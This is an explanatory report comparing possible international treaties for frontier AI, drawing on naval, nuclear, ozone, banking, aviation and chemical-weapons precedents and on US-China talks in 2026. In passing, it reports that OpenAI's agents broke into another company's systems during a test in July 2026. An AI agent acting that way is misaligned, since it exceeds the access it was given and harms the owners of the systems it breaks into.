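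The Washington Naval Treaty did not cap total numbers of cruisers and other smaller warships, so governments had to hold another conference, in London in 1930, to deal with them. An AI treaty that capped only the size of training runs would leave a similar gap, because developers could use the same chips for experiments or for running finished models.

In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would fear a first strike and build more missiles. The parties also promised to discuss limits on any future missile defence that worked on different physical principles, according to the arms control group NTI.

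The AI equivalent would limit one dangerous application, such as a system for finding and disabling the other side's nuclear forces, and leave general development alone. That would probably be easier to agree on than a cap on training, but it would be harder to check, because a general-purpose model might do the job among many others and there would be no radar or launcher to count. Article VII of the treaty (text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) also let both sides modernise their permitted systems. A similar clause for AI would allow large gains in capability, since developers keep getting more out of the same chips.

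New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, down from around 12,000 at the height of the Cold War. Over fifteen years, the two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). When the treaty expired in February 2026, Trump called it badly negotiated and said he wanted a new one, and the White House said he wanted to bring China into the talks. Moscow had offered to extend the limits, but Washington declined to discuss it, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (August 2026).

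A third party that acquires the technology could therefore undermine a pact between two possessors. It is also discouraging that the United States and Russia, the two governments with the most experience limiting each other's weapons, now have no such limits in force.

### The NPT bargain, step by step

The NPT first settles who counts as a possessor. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so by then: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The rest of the bargain, in the text published by the UN's disarmament office as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, runs as follows:

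1. The five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states make them (Article I).
2. Every other party promises not to receive, make or seek help in making them (Article II).
3. Those other parties let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their peaceful nuclear material goes into weapons (Article III).
4. All parties, including the five, supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only where the IAEA's checks apply (also Article III).
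5. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it promise to do so (Article IV).
6. All parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament (Article VI).

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states can keep their warheads without breaking the NPT, whereas a ban would require its parties to destroy them. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, the treaty doesn't require the five to accept IAEA inspections, and each of them can block an amendment. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons, and has stayed out.

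Many states accepted such unequal terms because the treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, along with help for their power stations. Most had no serious plan to build a bomb themselves and were more worried that a neighbour might.

Applied to AI, the bargain would let the United States and perhaps China keep their frontier developers, while other states gave up training frontier models in return for access to existing ones. States would first disagree over the cutoff date for counting as a possessor. Suppose the treaty defined a possessor as any state where a developer had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before 1 January 2027. The United States would qualify through Grok 4 alone, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. China might not qualify, if its best models used as little compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. A test based on capability would include China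 but lead to disputes over which benchmarks to use.

Sharing the benefits is a deeper problem. Inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, so a state can run a reactor while showing that it is not making a bomb. But an AI model that helps a hospital write software may also be able to break into a company's computers. The possessors could keep the weights and offer access over the internet, but the recipients would then depend on a service that a foreign government can interrupt, as the US government did with Mythos and Fable in June 2026.

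### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would control chips instead of models. It borrows the NPT's rule on exports. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. Other states could not import the chips in such quantities until they complied. The agency would also set standards for frontier development, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to the benefits.

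Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, compares AI training to uranium enrichment, since both need a scarce input and large, conspicuous plants. He thinks AI chips may even be easier to control. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The controls would cover roughly one chip in 400,000. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't stockpile them and then ignore the rules for long.

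He proposed four phases:

1. Governments give each advanced chip an identity and record its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.
2. Sellers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build controls into the hardware. One would send the chip a coded challenge and time its reply, since a chip that smugglers had moved from Europe to China would answer slightly late. Another would make the chip slow down or stop without a regularly renewed digital certificate.
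4. Members withhold chips from states that stay outside the agency.

Governments could carry out the first three phases just to tighten existing export controls, and only the last phase turns the tracking scheme into something like the NPT. That makes the plan easier to start than a treaty that needs everything agreed at once. The agreement has no cut-off date and no permanent class of privileged states, and members would accept the safeguards for their own developers. But the chip-making states would have most of the power over who gets in, and the plan has nothing like the NPT's promise to disarm.

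Belfield raised three objections to his own proposal. The agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, it would look arrogant to importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and it would antagonise China. He replied that American export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded states a way back in. This reply is reasonable, but less convincing if a government would rather build its own chips than earn the right to import them.

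There are signs of this in China. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. The Straits Times reported that he also thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they are, an offer of Nvidia's very best chips might still tempt Beijing. But Trump said the same day that he wanted to sell China only "older chips".

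Belfield expected the agency to consist of American allies at first, without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over export controls and fears of espionage. The treaty would then centre on the states that have the chip industry and omit one of the two leading countries for frontier developers. His case also assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, and he conceded that big algorithmic advances would weaken it. Kimi K2 Thinking looks like an early example of such an advance.

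### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Washington and Beijing have held bilateral talks on AI, much as two possessors would, but have not limited anything yet. Before the September summit, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng spent about eight hours in New York discussing, among other things, a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The leaders then set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same two outcomes.

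Neither the U.S. nor China defined an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The Tribune argued that the Cold War hotline of 1963 worked because both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like. An AI incident could be a stolen model, a break-in by an autonomous agent or a stock market crash.

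The channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this kind of case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and pointed out that nobody knows how either government would reassure the other.

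Before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including those on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. China threatened countermeasures.

The meeting was friendly but produced little. The Chinese account included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a stable relationship, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's wording, reproduced in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Bessent went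 further, claiming that humans must be involved in military decisions.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

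Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of their content or timing. By early December 2026 the two countries had agreed on a dialogue and a channel, made general statements about human control, and promised these guardrails. They had published no cap on training, no inspection arrangement and no duty on any developer. A channel can precede real limits, as the 1963 hotline preceded the ABM Treaty by nine years, but AI developers would release a great many models in that time.

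### Who possesses a company's model?

The possessor of a warhead is clearly the government that owns it, but the possessor of a frontier model could be the company that owns the weights, the state where that company is based, or the state where the computers are.

If a treaty defines possession as ownership, the US government does not possess a model that OpenAI owns and trains in Texas, and the treaty's main duties apply to no one. The Washington Naval Treaty had a better test. Article V prohibited oversized ships "constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any party, which made a government answerable for private shipyards on its territory, whoever had placed the order. An AI treaty could apply the same wording to training, which would make the United States the possessor of every model that companies train there.

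That reading is the sensible one, though it makes a government responsible for work it doesn't direct. In 1922 a government could stop most battleship building by cancelling its own orders, but OpenAI has its own customers and could keep working without government orders. The US government has some control through export rules, and some influence through its accord with six firms, but it would need a law to enforce a cap reliably.

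An AI treaty would need a different rule on transfers from the NPT's. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes private firms as well as foreign governments. With AI, private firms have the technology from the start, so a treaty would have to prohibit transfers abroad instead, and define them. Giving a model's weights to a foreign cloud company should count as a transfer. Selling access probably shouldn't, because a foreign customer who sends questions to a model on OpenAI's servers cannot copy it, or keep using it after OpenAI closes the account.

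Governments could also come to possess the technology themselves. Belfield suggested a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, which could eventually carry out all their frontier training together. The partnership would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He considered a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, so China would still face a rival possessor.

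It is harder to assign responsibility for a model trained abroad. A Chinese developer's subsidiary, registered in Singapore, might rent chips in a Malaysian data centre that belongs to an American firm. The wording of Article III of the NPT would not settle which state is responsible, because it covers activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "under its control anywhere", and more than one of the four countries could meet one of those tests. Under a treaty with national quotas, each government would say that the training run counted against another country's quota.

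The naval treaty dealt with a version of this problem. A yard building a warship for a country outside the treaty had to respect the same size limits, and its government had to tell the other parties when the contract was signed and when work on the keel began. For AI, the simplest rule would be to count the run once, against the parent company's home state, and to require the host state to report the rental contract and the start of training. But if Malaysia had not joined the treaty, only China would have to report the run, and it would have the least reason to do so.

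The ABM Treaty took a blunter approach and barred each side from deploying missile defences outside its own territory. An equivalent rule for AI would require companies to do their frontier training at home, where the other side can at least see the data centres by satellite. Trump is moving in that direction for economic reasons, and said in November that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad. But the US can drop that policy at will, and a treaty would need the same promise from China.

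If a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people in dozens of countries may have copies within a day. The distinction between possessors and everyone else then disappears for that model, and the NPT's bargain no longer works, because states have no reason to renounce a model they can download. A treaty could still ban publication. The closest precedent is the ABM Treaty, whose parties promised not to give other states blueprints of the systems it restricted. Belfield's chip controls would also help a little, since a country with limited chips could run a few copies of a published model but couldn't serve millions of users.

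A ban on publishing model weights would mainly affect China, where many leading developers release theirs. The Tribune lists open-source models among the subjects the two governments still disagree on. Beijing would presumably want something in return, most obviously advanced chips, much as Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for a freeze on island fortifications.

### Whether a deal between possessors is worth having

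Supporters of this kind of treaty can argue that it needs few signatures. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, and Belfield estimates that governments could concentrate on five to ten companies. The two countries would not have to wait for forty parliaments to ratify the treaty, and they could negotiate details that would be unmanageable among 190 delegations.

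Possessor-centred treaties can also appeal to self-interest. The naval powers that agreed to limit battleships did not trust one another, and the American and Japanese navies each planned for war against the other. They signed because the race was expensive and none of them was sure to gain from it. The United States and China share an interest in avoiding a war that starts with a misunderstood cyber attack, but it is less clear that they share an interest in slower AI development. Governments paid for battleships out of taxes, so a limit saved them money at once. Private investors pay for most AI data centres, so finance ministers tend to see them more as growth than as an expense.

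Critics object that such a treaty lets powerful states write the rules. The Tribune reports that India has argued AI governance must not freeze the gap in capability. The newspaper also warns that Washington and Beijing could decide what counts as an "incident" or a dangerous threshold and then present the result to everyone else. The objection is weaker against a mutual limit than against a keep-and-renounce bargain. India would give up nothing under a mutual limit, and would benefit if the two powers behaved more cautiously. Under an NPT for AI, India would be asked to give up an industry, perhaps permanently. The NPT shows that most states will accept inequality when they don't much want what is forbidden, but many governments want their own frontier AI.

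Whether a treaty also preserves the leader's advantage depends on what it limits. Quotas set in proportion to existing stocks would preserve the American lead, as the Washington Naval Treaty's 10:10:6 ratio was meant to preserve American superiority over Japan. Naval officers in Tokyo resented that ratio until Japan left the treaty. An equal cap on each training run would let Chinese developers catch up to the cap and then hold both sides there. China would prefer the equal cap and the United States the quotas, so drafters cannot remove China's objection without creating the opposite one in Washington.

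The most immediate obstacle is that the side that is ahead may see no reason to sign. The American government believes it is well ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence gives him more room to approve talks, but Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The naval precedent offers some encouragement on this point. The United States was on course to outbuild Britain in 1921 but still called the conference, partly because American voters wanted disarmament. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties showed their opposition to unlimited data centre growth, according to KJZZ, though they objected more to noise and pollution near their homes than to superintelligence. Britain's reason for signing may matter more. It gave up a lead that it expected to lose anyway, whereas the United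 States does not yet expect to lose its lead in AI.

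## Framework conventions, inspection agencies and shared standards

A government that refuses to cap its companies' training runs might still agree to keep negotiating, admit inspectors, or apply the same safety rules as its trading partners, and each of these smaller steps has its own kind of agreement. A framework convention sets aims and creates institutions, leaving specific duties to later treaties called protocols. An inspection agency is a permanent international body whose staff check whether states comply with their commitments. In a system of shared standards, regulators or experts write common rules, each member state applies them to its own companies, and members restrict trade with states that don't apply them.

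To compare these designs, suppose an American developer has its chips and staff ready and plans to start a training run next month that would cross a threshold governments have agreed to treat as dangerous. A useful agreement has to ensure that someone notices the plan in time and has the power to stop it.

### Framework conventions: a general duty first, limits later

The most successful framework convention is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (unrelated to the Vienna Convention on treaty law). Governments promised to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the layer, and to cooperate on research and monitoring. They didn't agree to cut the output of any chemical. The United States and several other countries had wanted controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, but the European Community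 preferred a different kind of limit, and the negotiators postponed the question.

Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments returned to the talks and in September 1987 signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels and required developed countries to halve both by 1999. In 1990 and 1992 the parties tightened the schedule, and developed countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. Developing countries had ten more years and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

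The Montreal Protocol's trade rules penalized countries that stayed out. Parties could not import the listed chemicals from non-parties, or later export to them, unless the non-party showed that it was meeting the limits anyway. The industry also had few producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and once it came to support international limits in 1986, it had a commercial reason to want its rivals bound too, since it expected to sell the substitutes. The limits applied to countries, and each government decided how to divide its allowance. The United States gave companies quotas based on their 1986 output.

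Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, and treaty members could withhold advanced chips from non-members, as they would under Belfield's agency. But frontier AI has no obvious substitute. DuPont could replace a CFC with another refrigerant and keep its customers, while an AI developer that gave up its next model could sell only its existing ones.

Other framework conventions have moved far more slowly. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, point out that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention it belongs to, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argued that states choose a framework because they are deadlocked, so they will probably struggle to agree on a protocol with real duties as well. In the ozone case, new evidence and a change in the industry's position broke the deadlock.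 The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was new evidence of a kind, but it hasn't yet changed the US government's position.

Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI think a framework convention may be the most workable treaty for AI. They fear that without one, two rival systems will emerge. The United States and its allies would adopt safety rules light enough to protect their lead, while a group around China would emphasise sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries. The vague common duties in a framework convention could keep both groups in one treaty while they argued over the details.

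To avoid stalling, a framework convention on frontier AI could set detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. It would list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. An international institution would verify compliance from the start, and a country's access to other members' markets could depend on meeting risk management standards.

This approach assumes that states already agree on something specific, which is its weak point. Villalobos and Maas suggest, for example, prohibiting highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. That may have looked like a modest red line in 2024, but companies now sell agents designed for long tasks, and neither the United States nor China is proposing to ban them.

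Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues published another outline in 2024, with nine possible protocols. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe its proposed safety rules in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Only a joint international laboratory could develop models beyond a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models beyond an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

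One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

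The convention requires parties to apply its rules in full only to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties can exempt work that protects national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Villalobos and Maas consider these exceptions significant gaps, and add that most of the convention's duties repeat existing international rules.

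The American developer could therefore start its run without breaching the Council of Europe convention, even if the United States had ratified it, because training happens before anyone can use the model. A new framework convention would constrain the developer little more in its early years. If it required governments to take appropriate measures, France could complain that Washington was ignoring the danger, and Washington could reply that it had studied the risk and was satisfied. France would need a protocol with a numerical limit to win that argument. The ozone negotiators took two and a half years to get from the convention to the protocol, which was quick by the standards of framework conventions.

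### Inspection agencies

Politicians who want international supervision of AI usually mention the IAEA, the agency that checks civilian nuclear material under the NPT. It opened in 1957, after more than ten years of negotiation over its statute (Baker, 2024, *International law and advanced AI*). A state without nuclear weapons signs an agreement with the agency, declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors visit the declared sites, including privately owned power stations, check the material against the accounts, and install cameras and seals.

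For decades, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly inspected sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors short-notice access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. It applies only to states that choose to accept it.

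The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot force its way into a country, seize uranium, close a plant or fine its owner. It doesn't license reactors, and its safety standards are mostly advice. If a government turns inspectors away, the agency's 35-member board can report that state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response. The board reported North Korea in 1993, after the government refused access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

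The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. If an AI treaty copied that arrangement, inspectors could demand access to a data centre in Brazil but could visit only the American and Chinese ones that those governments offered.

The agency's reviews of safety culture at nuclear plants might be easier to adapt to AI than its better-known work. Safety culture means the attitudes and habits that determine whether staff put safety first. To judge it, the agency's teams visit plants, read procedures, interview employees and look at how managers allocate resources. Scholefield and colleagues want auditors to do the same at AI developers. An auditor can learn a lot this way without solving the harder problem of measuring how dangerous a model is.

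Governments considered a much stronger nuclear agency before they settled for the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a plan for an International Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry and license and inspect the rest. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

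The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan because it wanted existing bombs destroyed before international controls took effect, and it refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

International ownership leaves less to detect than inspection does, because the authority does all the dangerous work itself. Several proposals for AI revive the idea as a joint laboratory that alone could train models above a certain size. Tolga Bilge's draft, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, would give this work to a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and set a higher limit that even the laboratory could not exceed.

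The 1946 dispute over international control of atomic energy would probably recur, since the leading country would want controls working before it gave anything up, and its rival would want the leader to give something up first. The shareholders of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to sell their most valuable work to an international body, or their governments would take it.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

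The most prominent recent appeal for an AI agency asks for much less than Baruch did. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it on 21 September 2026. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
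2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, report serious safety incidents to one another, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

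The 22 signatories come from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (whose president and prime minister both signed), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remains open to leaders of other countries. The governments of the United States and China, which have direct authority over most frontier developers, have not endorsed any of the three requests.

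Stubb hopes to bring both countries in. He told POLITICO that he personally favoured a new UN body like the IAEA, but he left its form open to avoid putting off people who distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause. Støre also compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews's *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

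These concessions didn't persuade Washington. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the same week, according to the Future of Life Institute president's response to the UN meetings (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argued that the European Union and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The IAEA's history supports his point about delay. But a law against hacking mainly punishes a developer after its system has broken into something, and the developer in the test case hasn't trained its model yet.

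An agency modelled on the IAEA might discover that developer's plan if the United States had declared the data centre and let inspectors in. The treaty's rules would determine what happened next. Baker describes a milder rule, under which states would notify one another or the treaty body before training an advanced system so that they could discuss precautions, and a stricter one, under which the other states or the treaty body would have to approve the run. Only the stricter rule would let anyone refuse permission, a power the IAEA does not have over nuclear reactors. Under a Baruch-style authority, the developer could not lawfully start the run.

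The September call suggests an institution that would bring states together once a model had crossed the threshold. The call asks companies to test before deployment, so the American developer could finish training the model and use it internally without ignoring any of the three requests.

### Shared standards, enforced by access to markets

Large banks in different countries follow similar rules on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when loans go bad. The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators. The committee has no legal power over any bank, so its members write the standards into their own national rules.

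Since 2011 the committee and a related body, the Financial Stability Board, have singled out the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. Regulators score big banks on their size, cross-border business, links to other financial firms, complexity and how hard they would be to replace. Each year the board publishes a list of about thirty banks that must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of their risk-weighted assets and rising with their score.

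Countries cooperate partly because their banks want to work abroad. American regulators, for example, can refuse to let a foreign bank open a branch if its home authorities don't supervise it adequately. The United States is under less pressure to cooperate. The Basel Committee finished its last big package of rules in 2017, and eight years later American regulators had still not adopted the final part.

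An annual list of developers would suit frontier AI because there are so few of them. Regulators could choose them by compute, capabilities and number of users, without needing a permanent definition of frontier AI. Moonshot, which trained a strong model with little compute, could be listed for its models' capabilities. Some developers also want common standards for testing models. Aguirre recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for them when they briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026.

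Aviation also has a system for checking national regulators. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, states must normally accept one another's aircraft and pilot certificates if they meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO's safety auditors examine whether each country's aviation authority has adequate laws, trained inspectors and the power to deal with an unsafe airline. ICAO can publish the auditors' findings but cannot ground aircraft.

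The United States also assesses foreign aviation regulators, and restricts their countries' airlines if the regulators fall short. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's aviation authority, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until the authority regained its rating in September 2023. The airlines lost business because of their regulator's rating, which gave them a strong reason to press their government to improve.

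In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called jurisdictional certification. According to Scholefield and colleagues, an International AI Organisation would certify that a state was enforcing international standards on the developers in its jurisdiction. Developers would need a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, and cloud companies could turn away customers without one. Certified states would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Belfield's agency would deny chips to outsiders, but these trade restrictions would also hurt a country that already had plenty of chips, because its companies would lose foreign customers.

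Certification also limits how much the international body needs to know. Its auditors could examine a country's licensing office without seeing any company's model weights, which might make the plan easier for China and the United States to accept. But a regulator with excellent procedures could still make a bad decision about a particular model.

Governments can also restrict access to their markets without waiting for a treaty. Aguirre called on every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and to require licences both before development and before release. This would be quicker than a treaty, but a developer might face dozens of different sets of requirements, a problem that ICAO's common standards solve for airlines.

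In the test case, the developer would have to apply to an American regulator for a licence. If the regulator refused, the cloud company would have to turn the developer away, which would stop the run from starting without the need for an inspector. If the regulator approved a run it should have refused, the other members could withdraw the United States' certificate and stop buying American AI. But that would take time, hurt their own businesses, and probably come after the developer had finished the model. The United States could put pressure on Mexico because Mexican airlines needed American passengers, but few countries could do the same to the United States over AI.

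### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and then proposed their own, the conditional AI safety treaty. Like a ban, it would set a compute threshold, but a developer could cross it if the model passed inspection during development. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it.

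Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would evaluate each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. The developer would have to convince them that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If they decided the risk was unacceptable, the state would have to make sure development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's information security, risk management and safety culture. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute those customers used.

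An international institution could do the site inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but the states would enforce the rules. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues say the United States and China would have to join for it to work, and they would not exempt a joint international laboratory from the threshold.

The conditional treaty combines the site visits of inspection agencies with the common tests of standards bodies, and regular revision gives it some of the flexibility of a framework convention. It also sensibly puts the burden of proof on developers. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's observation that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers hard biology questions may still be unable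 to help an amateur make a weapon. If regulators had to prove danger, a developer could use that uncertainty to justify continuing, whereas under the conditional treaty it would count against the developer.

The institutes would still need tests they could trust. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. An institute that took this literally would never approve anything, which would turn the treaty into a ban, while one under pressure from its government might approve nearly everything.

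Political pressure is a serious worry because the institutes are national. Marta Ziosi and colleagues, whose work the proposal draws on, expect that security concerns may limit an institute's most sensitive tests to models developed in its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models. International inspectors could check that a pause was real, but the proposal has no procedure for cases where Beijing thinks an American institute has passed a dangerous model.

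The American developer could begin its training run under this treaty if it accepted the audits and tests. A bad result halfway through would stop the run, which is more than a general duty or a meeting of states would achieve. However, the danger might appear only in the finished model, or during the test itself, as it did with OpenAI's agents. The US government would have to give the order to pause.

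## Binding companies through their governments

Like the conditional treaty, most treaties reach companies through governments, which use their own laws, licences and courts to make companies comply. Baker expects states would do most of the enforcing even if a treaty placed duties directly on companies. The strength of almost any frontier AI treaty will therefore depend on how able and willing governments are to control the developers they host.

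### How chemical weapons rules reach a private plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most developed example, because its rules apply to thousands of commercial plants that have never made a weapon. Under Article VI, each state party must ensure that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. According to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, Article VII requires each state to enforce this through laws that include criminal penalties, and to report those laws to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspection body in The Hague. The Biological Weapons Convention also covers private firms. According to CBW Events, a website on chemical and biological weapons diplomacy, it applies to all activity within a state party, not just work that the government owns or runs.

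Under Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, any company, university or individual working with certain toxic chemicals must give the government information on request and admit OPCW inspectors. The responsible government office deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Anyone who wants to make, hold or use the most dangerous chemicals also needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025.

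The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. A fourth category covers ordinary chemical plants that could be converted to weapons production. The inspection counts below are from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), and the averages are calculated from the totals in OPCW (2025).

| Category | What it covers | Inspections in 2025 | Average inspector-days per inspection, 2024 |
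|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses | 11 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | Other toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients, with some commercial uses | 49 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities, such as phosgene | 10 | 10 |
| Other plants | Sites making more than 200 tonnes of common organic chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes if these contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 130 | 8 |

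Companies tell their government each year what they made and what they plan to make. The government reports past activity to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year, and planned activity at least 60 days before the next year starts. The OPCW then chooses sites and sends inspectors to check the plants against the declarations. In 2025 it inspected industrial sites in 39 countries. Three inspections were at British plants making common organic chemicals, and inspectors took samples at one. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026, but its director-general warned in March that rising travel costs and worsening security might make that impossible.

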